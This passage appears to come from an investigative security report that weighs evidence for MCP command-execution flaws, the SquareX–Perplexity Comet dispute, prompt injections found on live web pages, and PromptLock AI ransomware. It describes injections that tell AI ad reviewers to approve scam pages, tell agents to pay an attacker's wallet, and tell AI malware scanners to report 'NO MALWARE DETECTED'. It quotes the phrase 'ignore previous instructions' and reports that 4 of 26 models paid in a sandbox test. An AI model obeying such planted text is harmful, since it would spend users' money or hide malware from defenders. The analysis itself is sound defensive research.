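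The best support for this view is that many independent teams, including experienced ones, made the same mistake. OX Security lists five earlier CVEs in which other researchers had reported the same weakness in individual products. When so many developers misuse a kit in the same way, its design is probably part of the cause.

The promise of instant protection is less convincing, because a project gets the new kit only when its developers update, and many would have to change their own code first. OX Security also showed with Flowise how weak a list of approved commands can be. LiteLLM, a gateway through which companies send requests to many AI models, adopted such a list anyway. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) says that LiteLLM checks the command's name and permits seven commands, including npx and python. Both can run whatever code their arguments contain. LiteLLM's other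 main change, which limits the test pages to administrators, probably does more good.

OX Security also suggested a more modest change, which would require developers to set a flag with "unsafe" in its name before the kit ran arbitrary commands. The flag wouldn't stop attackers once a developer had set it, but it would warn developers just before they made the mistake. This is the hardest proposal for Anthropic to dismiss, because it leaves the purpose of stdio intact.

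After the research, OX Security added a check to its own product that flags code in which user input flows into a stdio setting. This is a narrower issue than the one in the company's headline, because the mistake is in downstream code. A project that uses the kit as Anthropic intended would pass the check.

### 150 million downloads

The headline figures measure how widely people use MCP, though OX Security presents them as the extent of the danger. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, its summary page for the research, reports 150 million downloads of the MCP software development kits in four programming languages.

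A download counter goes up each time a person or program fetches a package. Many companies rebuild their software automatically and fetch the packages again for each build. A team that does this 20 times a day adds 7,300 downloads a year for one product. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, which sides with OX Security on the main question, warns that automated builds and mirrors inflate such counts and advises readers to treat the 150 million figure as an estimate. Many of the real installations will use network connections instead of stdio, or take their commands only from the developer.

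The researchers ran a scan and, according to VentureBeat, found 7,000 servers on public internet addresses with stdio active. This is a firmer number, but a stdio server has no network address of its own, so outsiders can reach only the application around it. Whether they can change the command depends on that application's pages and logins.

VentureBeat reports that the 200,000 figure is extrapolated from the 7,000 systems the scan found. That implies about 28 unseen systems for every one found, a ratio OX Security hasn't explained. If the scan missed them because they are on private networks, an outsider can't connect to them directly.

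The qualifications soon disappeared. OX Security's main report gives a maximum of "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances", but a later OX Security page, *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover*, gives a minimum of "200K+ exposed servers". That page also gives the number of downloads as "50M+", although its title says 150 million. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* says 200,000 servers are "at risk". VentureBeat explains the extrapolation near the top of its article but ends by saying that OX Security "documented" 200,000 servers.

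Other researchers have measured how many reachable systems are open. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, found more than 2,650 Flowise systems on the internet, of which 92 (about 3 per cent) were exposed, and more than 300 LangFlow systems, of which 25 (about 8 per cent) had no login. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that the security vendor Wiz tested 3,074 public LiteLLM servers and found that 294 (9.6 per cent) accepted the default master key.

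These shares don't measure the flaw OX Security reported, and they can't simply replace its figures. Marr found systems by guessing web addresses with names such as "ai" and "llm", so his sample may be unusual. OX Security also counted 915 public LangFlow systems and says that LangFlow gives any visitor a working session token, which would make far more than 8 per cent vulnerable. But the surveys show how large the gap between reachable and open systems can be, and OX Security published no comparable test across its 7,000 servers.

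### Commands that did run

The evidence from individual products is much better, because testing a live product requires no assumptions about how customers configure the software. OX Security ran commands on six live platforms with real users. On Letta, a service for building agents with long-term memory, the settings page offered only network connections. The researchers intercepted their own browser's request, changed the connection type to stdio, and ran a command on Letta's production servers.

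The main report also lists ten flaws with CVE numbers. Three had fixes at the time, one product had added a warning, and OX Security had only reported the other six. The list mistakenly gives Bisheng and another product, Jaaz, the same number, an error the fuller advisory corrects. Each entry concerns a downstream product, so the list is good evidence that developers misuse the kits, but it doesn't settle whether the kits are at fault.

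The best confirmation comes from LiteLLM, whose own executives described the flaw and fixed it. Dholakia and Jaffer add that an attacker needed a valid key. The official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026), appeared only in July. It includes a severity score of 9.8 from CISA, calculated as if no login were needed. With a low-privilege login required, the score would be 8.8. The mistake may have arisen because the entry leaves out the word "authenticated", which OX Security had used to describe the flaw.

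A closely related flaw affects two LiteLLM pages where users could test a server before saving it. OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) rates it 8.7 under CVSS 4.0 and lists a login as required to exploit it. CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 8 June. The Hacker News (2026) reported that, at the time, nobody had said publicly who was attacking, how, or whether they had succeeded.

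Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reported in August that attackers had used the test pages on Wiz's LiteLLM decoy servers to submit a fake MCP server. The server's command downloaded a cryptocurrency miner and then returned a valid MCP reply, so the test appeared to succeed. The command began with "python3", which is on LiteLLM's approved list, so a check on the name alone would not have stopped it.

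A week before CISA's listing, the security firm Horizon3.ai showed that attackers could also skip the login on some servers by using a flaw in older versions of Starlette, a software component that LiteLLM uses. Horizon3.ai rated the two flaws together 10.0. Wiz says that other researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks using both flaws, although CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42271 (GCVE-0-2026-42271)* (2026) shows ransomware use as unknown in the June listing. Wiz's evidence comes from decoys, which hold nothing of value, so it shows that criminals use the technique but not what they have gained from it.

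### What a refusal is evidence of

Anthropic confirmed the behaviour and disputed responsibility for it, so its refusals are not evidence that the attacks fail. In the case of the AI browser Comet, by contrast, the maker denied the finding itself. Intended behaviour can still be unsafe. Criminals were exploiting the stdio pattern in LiteLLM within two months of OX Security's report, even though the kits were working as designed.

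A refusal doesn't prove negligence either. OX Security names LangChain, Amazon's AWS Labs, NVIDIA and GitHub Copilot among the projects that also regarded the behaviour as expected. Some said that users are meant to run code, some that developers are responsible for what they build, and some that the code runs in a sandbox. Agreement among makers is weak evidence, because all of them save work by refusing, but it suggests that Anthropic was following a common convention. Rejecting an easy change that broke nothing would be stronger evidence of negligence, and OX Security's proposed warning flag comes close to being such a change.

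Customers will not get a patch, and there may be no CVE entry to alert them, since LayerX's report gives no CVE number. They therefore depend more on the security vendor's advice, which may go further than its evidence. LayerX recommends that nobody use MCP connectors on systems where security matters, but its demonstration supports only a narrower precaution. A user can keep the calendar if they remove the extension that runs commands or make Claude ask before each command.

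## Comet: a dispute over preconditions and replication

In November 2025, the browser security firm SquareX reported a flaw in Comet, an AI browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Perplexity called the report "entirely false" and "fake security research". It conceded much less than Anthropic, which accepted that the attacks on its software worked and disputed only who should prevent them. Perplexity also switched off the feature that SquareX had attacked.

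### Fifteen days' notice

SquareX says it reported the flaw privately on 4 November and got no reply. Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, disputes this in TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, saying that SquareX sent a link to a Google document that Perplexity couldn't open and never answered a request for access. SiliconANGLE's *SquareX warns hidden API in Perplexity’s Comet browser enables full device takeover* (2025) gives a third version, in which Perplexity "had declined to comment", and settling which is right would take the emails between the companies.

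Some indirect evidence supports Perplexity, which acted on at least one report that it could read. In August the security company Hacktron had emailed Perplexity about a different flaw in Comet. Perplexity fixed it within a day and paid a $6,000 reward, according to Hacktron's *Securing Perplexity’s AI Browser from a One-Click UXSS* (2025).

SquareX went public on 19 November, fifteen days after its private report.

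### From a web page to the operating system

A browser normally keeps websites in a sandbox, so a page can't start programs on the computer or read its files. Extensions can do more than pages, but they still need a separate arrangement, with the user's consent, to reach a program outside the browser.

SquareX's press release *Obscure MCP API in Comet Browser Breaches User Trust* (2025) describes an interface, "chrome.perplexity.mcp.addStdioServer", through which Comet's built-in extensions could run any command on the user's computer. The name suggests that Perplexity meant it for adding local MCP servers over stdio, the method OX Security later criticised in Anthropic's software development kits. In September 2025 TestingCatalog, a site that looks for unreleased features, had found signs of local MCP support in test versions of Comet.

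SquareX examined two extensions built into Comet. The Analytics extension collects browser data, and the Agentic extension carries out tasks for the user. Neither appeared in Comet's list of extensions, and users couldn't turn them off. Only pages on perplexity.ai and its subdomains could communicate with them.

A separate report, Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet*, describes much the same design, in which a perplexity.ai page starts the extensions and passes tasks to the one that controls the browser, and the extensions update themselves from Perplexity's servers. Zenity doesn't mention the disputed interface, but Perplexity confirmed that it existed, calling it "simply how Comet can run MCPs locally". The dispute was about who could use it and whether the user had to agree first.

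### The impostor

SquareX's demonstration began with a malicious extension posing as the Analytics extension. The researchers gave it the real extension's identifying key, which anyone can find in the browser's developer console. They then turned on developer mode, a setting for people who write extensions, and installed the impostor by hand (sideloading). Underhill (2025) reports in *Hidden Comet Browser API Allowed Dangerous Local Command Execution* that Comet silently replaced the real extension with the impostor and hid it from the extensions list.

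The impostor put a script into a perplexity.ai page. The script passed a command to the Agentic extension, which used the interface to run the well-known ransomware WannaCry. SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* reports SquareX's claim that WannaCry ran as soon as the researchers reopened Comet and that they never saw a request for permission.

Perplexity objected that the video showed a person doing what SquareX claimed Comet's agent had done. Nishant Sharma, SquareX's head of security research, answered that his firm had never said Comet installed the malicious extension. The press release supports him, since it mentions sideloading. But neither the release nor SquareX's summary page, *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, mentions developer mode, and the summary page says the ransomware ran "without any user consent".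 A reader could easily miss that somebody had changed a setting and installed the extension by hand.

### What the attacker must already have

Perplexity judged the flaw by the attack in the video. SquareX said the video showed only one way to reach the interface, and that real attackers would more likely use cross-site scripting (XSS), which means running their own script on someone else's website. It said attackers could also intercept the victim's network traffic or compromise Perplexity itself.

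| Route | What the attacker needs | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor extension | A victim who turns on developer mode and installs the extension by hand | SquareX ran ransomware |
| Cross-site scripting | A flaw in a perplexity.ai page and a victim who opens that page | Hacktron controlled Comet's agent but couldn't run programs |
| Network interception | A position between the victim and Perplexity, and a way past the encryption | SquareX asserted it without a demonstration |
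| Compromise of Perplexity | An insider, or stolen access to its production systems | SquareX asserted it without a demonstration |

Readers can judge a precondition by comparing what attackers have before the attack with what they have afterwards. Someone who can talk a victim through developer mode and a manual installation could probably talk the same victim into running ransomware directly. The interface does let a malicious extension run programs, which it ordinarily can't do, but this route gives most people little reason to worry. In Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security*, Lionel Litty of the security vendor Menlo Security says the attack has to clear "a significant bar" and is no cause for panic. He also thinks Comet should never have let anyone replace a core component from the extensions page, even in developer mode.

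In the cross-site scripting route, by contrast, the attacker starts with a script in one page of one website and ends up in control of the computer. The case for a critical flaw therefore depends mostly on this route, which SquareX didn't demonstrate.

Hacktron's work from August shows that part of this route was realistic. Its researchers found that a logout page on a perplexity.ai subdomain would run a script placed in the page's address. One of Comet's built-in extensions accepted messages from every perplexity.ai subdomain, so a victim who opened a crafted link to that page gave the script access to the extension. The researchers used this access to read Gmail and to make Comet's agent change the user's name on Perplexity. They failed to run programs on the computer, either through the browser's privileged pages or by installing a malicious extension.

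Hacktron doesn't mention the interface SquareX found, which Perplexity may not have added by then. Perplexity had also fixed the logout page, so an attacker in November would have needed another flaw. But Hacktron's finding is hard to reconcile with Perplexity's statement to SecurityWeek that any risk was of people being "phished and convinced to manually load malware". Three months before that statement, Perplexity had paid for a report of an attack on Comet that required neither developer mode nor a sideloaded extension.

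Network interception is less plausible than SquareX suggests. The extension Hacktron examined accepted messages only from pages loaded over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, so an attacker on the victim's café network would also need a security certificate that the victim's browser trusted.

### Two accounts of consent

Perplexity called the claim that Comet didn't obtain consent "categorically false". According to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, the company said that users set up local MCP servers themselves, specify the exact command and confirm any further commands. Sharma replied that his team had not set up a server or specified any MCP command.

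Both sides could be right. Perplexity's help article on its separate Mac app describes a process like the one the company claims for Comet: the user installs a helper program, types a command, and is asked to confirm when a tool runs. If Comet asked for consent only in its settings page, an extension that called the interface directly would never trigger the request. OX Security later found a similar gap in Letta.

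Sharma overstated his case too. He said the attack worked on every Comet browser on Mac and Windows "without any additional configuration", although his team had turned on developer mode. He may have meant only that nobody had to configure an MCP server.

### How much of the report SquareX showed

| SquareX's statement | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor can replace a built-in extension | Demonstrated | The attack in the video depends on it |
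| The Agentic extension can run a program on the computer | Demonstrated | The program ran, and Perplexity confirmed that the interface existed |
| Comet doesn't ask the user first | Demonstrated on SquareX's account, but disputed | SquareX saw no request; Perplexity says users must consent |
| Cross-site scripting would lead to the same result | Inferred | The demonstration also used a script in a perplexity.ai page, but an impostor extension put it there |
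| One such flaw would give control of every Comet user's device | Inferred, and too broad | The script would reach only users who opened the affected page |
| It is "not if but when" an attacker will compromise Perplexity | Speculative | SquareX gives no evidence about Perplexity's defences |
| Perplexity might open the interface to other trusted sites | Speculative | SquareX bases this on a lack of documentation |

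The "not if but when" claim is almost impossible to refute because it has no deadline. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, December 2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent spent two weeks searching for Perplexity's credentials for Amazon's AI service but didn't breach Perplexity. The attempt shows that attackers are interested in the company, but one failure is little evidence of how the next attempt will go.

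### What the unannounced fix suggests

After SquareX published, the same attack produced the error message "Local MCP is not enabled". SquareX told Hackread that it and other researchers had still been able to carry out the attack the day before (*Comet Browser Flaw Lets Hidden API Run Commands on Users’ Devices*). Perplexity hadn't announced the change but acknowledged it when journalists asked, and said it had acted out of an "abundance of caution". Perplexity expected the publicity to make other people try their own attacks.

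Perplexity's fix was to switch off the feature, so the feature must have existed, which rules out the broadest reading of "entirely false". The fix is much weaker evidence that Comet ran commands without consent. The feature was new and had few users, so Perplexity had little to lose by turning it off and might have done so even if it was confident that its consent requests worked. A fix that broke something popular would have been stronger evidence. The timing doesn't show whether Perplexity ignored the private report or couldn't open it, because in either case it might have acted only after publication.

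The fix protected users but made the dispute harder to resolve, because anyone who wanted to check SquareX's claim now needed an old copy of Comet.

### Three researchers without names

SquareX told TechRadar that three external researchers had replicated the attack, and Sharma said they had done so independently on their own machines. If true, this makes it unlikely that the result came from something peculiar to SquareX's test computer. But SquareX is the only source for this claim, and readers can't tell whether the researchers wrote their own code or ran SquareX's, which version of Comet they used, or whether they have any connection to SquareX.

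Even if the researchers were named, their replications would add little, because Perplexity didn't deny that a person could turn on developer mode, install an impostor extension and run ransomware. The replications would matter if the researchers had recorded whether Comet asked for permission, or had reached the interface without an impostor extension.

A more useful test would have been fairly simple:

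1. Save the Comet installer, note the version numbers of the browser and its extensions, and block updates.
2. Install Comet on a clean computer and leave developer mode off.
3. Open a perplexity.ai page and use the browser's developer console to send the Agentic extension the message from SquareX's script, with a command that opens the calculator.
4. Record the whole screen, including any request for permission, and publish the message and the number of attempts.
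5. Repeat the test on the updated version, which should refuse.

The console runs what the researcher types as if it were part of the page, so typing a script there imitates cross-site scripting without attacking Perplexity's website. Sharma told Help Net Security that his team had used the impostor to show the danger "without compromising Perplexity". The console test would also have met that condition and answered the objection about developer mode. If the calculator had opened without a request for permission, Perplexity's account of consent would have been wrong. If it hadn't opened, SquareX could no longer have assumed that a script in the page was enough.

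### No ruling in 2026

The dispute was still unresolved in early December 2026. The entry *Comet* in MIT's AI Agent Index lists the hidden interface under known incidents and reported vulnerabilities, without judging who was right. Zscaler (2026), a much larger security vendor, announced on 5 February that it had bought SquareX. The purchase shows that a buyer valued SquareX's business, but it isn't evidence of whether Comet asked for consent.

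Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits published an audit it had carried out for Perplexity. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) divides Comet into two zones of trust, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. SquareX's complaint was essentially that the interface let commands cross from one zone to the other too easily. The audit focused on prompt injection, so it doesn't resolve the dispute, but readers do know who did the testing and how they approached it.

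In September, other researchers showed that a single malicious extension could hijack the AI features of five products, including Comet, and some of their demonstrations could reach files (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon*, 2026). They called the attack BragJack (Ofonagoro, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, 2026). It supports SquareX's general warning about AI browsers and extensions, but it requires a malicious extension already in the victim's browser, the precondition that Perplexity had called contrived.

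## Hidden instructions on live web pages: attempts, successes and losses

SquareX ran its attack on its own computers. In 2026 other security vendors reported prompt injections that strangers had planted on live websites, and some concluded that the technique had moved from research into real use. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes it as "being actively weaponized". Forcepoint's Ben Gibney calls it a "field-deployed threat" in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, although the post is about a laboratory test.

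### Four levels of evidence

"Real use" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The text exists. A page or email contains a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions".
2. It is aimed at an AI system. The context shows that the phrase is an order to a machine and not, for instance, an example in an article about security.
3. A system obeyed it. A log or a recording shows what the system did.
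4. Someone suffered a loss. There is a victim, or a payment that matches the attack.

A researcher's test can show that an AI system would obey hidden instructions, but only evidence from a system in ordinary use can show that one has done so. The writer's motive is a separate question for attempts, successes and losses alike, because pranksters and job applicants also hide instructions for AI systems.

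CISA counts a failed attempt by a real attacker as exploitation, so a vendor can fairly use the phrase "in the wild" at level two. But many readers will take it to mean that somebody has been harmed.

### Out of how many pages?

Google searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that publishes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. A simple search for suspicious phrases mostly found research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. Google therefore had its Gemini model judge each passage's intent and whether it seemed out of place on the page, then had people check the results.

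Many of the remaining injections were harmless. Some website owners wanted visiting assistants to change their tone, and others wanted AI summaries to include useful context. Businesses asked assistants to recommend them. One site tried to keep AI agents away by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data. It found some commands to delete the user's files too, but thought these were unlikely to work. It did not find significant numbers of the advanced attacks that researchers published in 2025.

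The only figure Google gives for its findings is a 32 per cent rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. That could mean a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. A snapshot of three billion pages is 50 per cent larger than one of two billion, so a difference in size could account for the whole increase. Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this.

The academic study *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing denominator, the number of web addresses searched. It covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot. A search for 3,963 phrases found 27,860 matches. Review confirmed 12,075 of these as instructions to a machine, so more than half of the level-one cases did not reach level two. The confirmed cases were on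 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

That is about eight pages in a million, or one host in 87,000. Khodayari and colleagues call the practice "widespread", which seems too strong. However, they describe their figures as a lower bound. Their search could miss disguised text, instructions in languages other than English, and sites that show the instructions only to AI agents.

The number of hosts is often more informative than the number of pages, because one owner can put the same text on every page of a site. For example, the 1,463 pages with instructions for the AI to tell a story were all on two hosts. Site owners wrote about 81 per cent of the confirmed injections. More than half of those were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. Text in a place that only machines read is good evidence of level two.

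To study motives, the researchers added about 3,300 cases from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for systems connected to the internet. The largest group of injections, 8,469 out of 15,387, was meant to spoil an AI's output, typically by demanding random numbers. The researchers class these as offensive, but many seem to be aimed at programs that copy a site's content, so the people who wrote them may have seen them as self-defence. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyright, and about 3,100 were meant to expose visiting bots. Only 157 contained commands for actions such as deleting a database, and 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions. None of the study's categories covers payments.

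Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the injected instructions. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. Small models reading plain text followed them most often, in 8 per cent of runs, probably because plain text removes the signs that somebody had hidden the instructions. The models could only write summaries, so the test doesn't show what an agent with access to email or a bank account would do.

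### Poems about corn

Unit 42 drew its cases from telemetry, the data that a vendor's products send back from customers' systems. Its best example, a scam page selling "military glasses", contained 24 hidden injections, including instructions for an AI ad reviewer to approve the page. The seller had an obvious motive, and no human customer would need those instructions, so this is strong evidence of a malicious attempt at level two.

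Unit 42 titles this part of its report "The First Real-World AI Ad Review Bypass with IDPI" (its abbreviation for indirect prompt injection). A bypass would be level three. But Unit 42 also says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an ad checker in real use.

Unit 42's report presents 12 cases and gives percentages for the attackers' aims, led by irrelevant output (28.6 per cent) and data destruction (14.2 per cent), but it gives no totals for the injections found or the pages scanned. Unit 42 rates severity by what the injection's author seems to want, because it has little information about which injections work. It therefore rates a hidden request to "delete your database" as Critical, however unlikely any agent is to comply. Its lowest category includes playful and protective text, but Unit 42 doesn't explain how it told a joke about deleting a database from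 a real attempt.

Forcepoint's collection shows the difficulty more clearly. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten "verified" cases that Forcepoint found by searching for four phrases, but it doesn't give the number of pages searched. One injection tells the AI to write a poem about corn, another tells it to repeat the word "cows", and a third is labelled "AI funnies". A fourth tells the AI not to "spit out the flag". Players in hacking competitions call the hidden answer the "flag".

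Sewani interprets the poem as a "distraction payload" and the label as cover for an attack, but a joke seems at least as likely. He warns that security articles can trigger false alarms and suggests checking whether the text is hidden and addressed to an AI. Those checks separate level one from level two, but a prank can also be hidden and addressed to an AI. Asking the site's owner might settle some cases. Vendors have made more serious mistakes about who was behind a finding. One mistook PromptLock, a university's research sample, for criminal malware.

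Sewani also writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but he describes no agent that took one. News coverage repeated the error. One of the ten pages contained instructions to visit an administrator's page. Sewani describes this as an attempt, but Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* reported that the site had "tricked an AI agent" into making the visit, which moved the case from level two to level three.

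The vendors' collections can't simply be added together either, because they overlap. One of Sewani's ten cases is a page with instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and the same website is among Unit 42's twelve.

### A wallet with payments in it

In July, Zscaler, which had bought SquareX earlier in the year, reported a more convincing criminal operation. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website posing as the manual for some Python software. The site contains hidden instructions for AI agents to buy a $3 licence key, supposedly to fix an error. An agent can pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet, and it then receives a fake key.

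Zscaler linked the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each leading to a similar site. The fake key makes a prank unlikely. A separate site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for AI models to rank it as the official one. The report lists 11 domains but does not give the number of sites Zscaler examined to find them.

The attacker's wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the 0.0012 ether the site requested. Zscaler suggests that the attacker may have used the same wallet in earlier scams. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* confirms that none of the payments matched the price. Even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent had obeyed, because the site showed human developers the same demand.

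Zscaler tested whether agents would pay by building one with a payment tool and no spending limit, then running it on 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four models paid, but the report doesn't say how many times Zscaler tested each model. The imitation of DeBank was less successful. No model trusted it when Zscaler also supplied the real site. GPT-5.4 trusted it when it appeared among other sources without the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 trusted it when it was the only page supplied.

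These results are useful, especially for anyone considering giving an agent a wallet. But they come from a test with simulated payments, though Zscaler says they demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". The criminals' sites are evidence of level two, and the test reached level three only in Zscaler's sandbox.

Press accounts treated this distinction differently. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) says the results came from Zscaler's own sandboxed tests. The headline of Paganini's *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (2026) doesn't mention this. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), went furthest. It says the attacks caused agents to make unauthorised payments, "resulting in financial losses", which is a level-four claim. The page labels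 this summary as AI-generated and says it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, but anyone who counts incidents in the database could still count a loss that Zscaler never reported.

### Romance novels and tools for sale

Sublime Security, which sells email protection, found phishing emails with large amounts of harmless text in a font too small for people to see. One contained an Adidas newsletter and another a whole romance novel. The senders apparently hoped that an AI filter would read the text and judge the email safe. Luke Wescott, an engineer at Sublime, told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases in one week, but he didn't say how many emails Sublime had scanned. He also said, "We did not see it work."

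This text may not have been aimed at language models. It gives no instructions, so it isn't prompt injection in the usual sense, and spammers were adding innocent words to fool simpler filters long before language models existed. The emails are clearly malicious, which rules out a prank. They definitely show level one, but only probably show level two.

Malware offers clearer examples of level two, because text inside malware requires little guesswork about motive. According to IT Brew, the vendor Check Point found malware in 2025 that instructed AI security tools to answer "NO MALWARE DETECTED". *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, September 2026) described a malicious script meant to interfere with defenders who use AI to analyse code. The prompt about nuclear weapons was presumably there to make the AI refuse to continue.

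Criminals also sell tools for making injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, which found them advertised for about $150 a month, describes programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. One sample PDF contains an instruction for an AI to send all of the user's spreadsheets to an email address. Proofpoint says an agent might not process the part of the file that contains this instruction.

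Proofpoint searched closed criminal forums but doesn't say how many forums or advertisements it examined. The samples belong at level two because the sellers' intentions are clear, but Proofpoint doesn't show that anyone has sent one to a victim. It calls the methods "still experimental" and says criminals have little reason to change while deceiving people still works so well. Underhill's headline for eSecurity Planet's August coverage of the research, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), suggested that criminals had already changed.

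### When detections double

A vendor's customer data is its best asset. An email security company sees messages sent to real people that no public archive contains. A web security company can catch a scam page that disappears before the next monthly snapshot. It can also see what a page does after it loads. The page selling military glasses, for example, assembled some of its instructions in the browser, so a search of the original source code would miss them.

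Unit 42's telemetry is a biased sample because it covers organisations that chose to buy the product and includes only what the product can detect. Its figures also differ considerably from those in the academic study by Khodayari and colleagues. Visible plain text accounted for 38 per cent of delivery methods in Unit 42's data, whereas the academic study found that at least 87 per cent of injections were hidden. Data destruction made up 14 per cent of the aims Unit 42 recorded, but destructive commands were 1 per cent of the academic sample. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Both sets of figures could be accurate, but neither a sample of vendor customers nor one of archived pages represents every page that AI agents read.

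Attacks can also appear to increase because a vendor has gained customers. Suppose a vendor scans email for 1,000 companies, each of which receives 100,000 messages a month. In January it finds 200 injections among 100 million messages. By July it has 2,000 similar customers and finds 400 injections among 200 million messages. The vendor can truthfully announce that detections have doubled, even though the rate stayed at two per million and the average customer was in no more danger.

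A rate can also mislead when the mix of customers changes. Suppose the 1,000 new customers are banks, which have always received four injections per million messages. The July total is 200 injections from the old customers and 400 from the banks, or three per million messages overall. The rate has risen by half, although no customer is receiving more injections. The vendor could avoid this error by comparing the same customers in both months.

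A comparison over time would also need to use the same detector. If an update helps the product catch twice as many injections, detections double even if the customers and the mail stay the same. Google handled this well by repeating its scan on several versions of the archive.

### No confirmed losses

The table places each report on the scale. The third column covers material found outside the laboratory, and the fourth covers researchers' own tests.

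| Report | Cases found, and out of how many | Level found outside the laboratory | Level reached in tests | Stronger claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No count, from snapshots of 2–3 billion pages | Two | No test described | Help Net Security's headline: "taking hold in the wild" |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion addresses | Two | Three, in 1.6 per cent of runs | Their own word "widespread" |
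| Unit 42 | 12 cases shown, total unknown | Two | No test described | Its own heading implies level three |
| Forcepoint, web pages | 10 cases, total unknown | Two, including likely jokes | No test described | Sewani and Hackread imply level three |
| Forcepoint, email summariser | None, as it was a laboratory test | None | Three | Gibney introduces it as a "field-deployed threat" |
| Zscaler | 11 domains, total unknown | Two | Three, with 4 of 26 models paying | Paganini's headline implies level three, the OECD entry level four |
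| Sublime Security | A few dozen emails in a week, total unknown | One, probably two | No test described | None; IT Brew quotes the finder's caveat |
| Proofpoint | Four kinds of tool, number of advertisements unknown | Two, in sellers' samples | No test described | Underhill's headline implies widespread use |
| The Hacker News on UAC-0099 | One malicious script | Two | No test described | None |

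None of these reports documents a confirmed loss of money or data to an injection that a real attacker planted, and none shows an AI system in ordinary use obeying such an injection. The payments to the wallet Zscaler found come closest, but nothing connects them to an AI agent.

This doesn't prove that there were no losses by December 2026. A developer might not notice that an agent had spent $3, and a company might never learn why a file had leaked. Scans of web pages can't detect either event, because they show only what an attacker wrote, not what an agent did after reading it. Agent makers and payment processors are better placed to look for losses. A log showing that an agent read the hidden text and then paid the attacker, together with a matching payment record, would be enough to confirm one.

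## PromptLock and the 80 per cent ransomware paper: two claims that were corrected

Two reports from 2025 concern attacks made with AI, not attacks on AI systems, but they are included here because their errors are unusually well documented. Both are about ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. In August the security vendor ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, but it was a prototype from New York University (NYU). In April a working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and staff of the security vendor Safe Security claimed that AI was behind 80 per cent of ransomware attacks. MIT took the paper offline in October.

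### Ransomware that requests its own code

PromptLock, as ESET named its discovery, contains written instructions for a language model where ordinary ransomware contains the code for finding and encrypting files. The main program sends these instructions to another server running gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model replies with short scripts, which the program runs on the victim's computer. After each script, the program sends back a log of what happened so that the model can correct any mistakes.

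The model picks out files that look sensitive, decides whether to copy, encrypt or destroy them, and writes a ransom note that refers to them. Its scripts differ from one run to the next, so antivirus software has trouble recognising them. But ESET's Anton Cherepanov, who found the sample, explained in the company's interview *The first known AI-written ransomware* that the main program stays the same and security software can flag it.

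*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes NYU's tests of the prototype on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. In each run, the researchers hid ten sensitive files among a few hundred files in total. The model named in ESET's samples found 63 per cent of the sensitive files on average. Its encryption code was correct in only one of the eight runs where it worked at all. An attacker could have allowed for most of the errors, but a few might have made files unrecoverable, a serious defect in ransomware because victims pay to get their files back. A larger model always wrote correct encryption code but often refused to read out private files.

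The prototype also leaves out much of what criminals have to do. It starts on a computer the attacker has already broken into, and it can't spread to other machines, gain extra privileges or evade security software.

### A sample without an author

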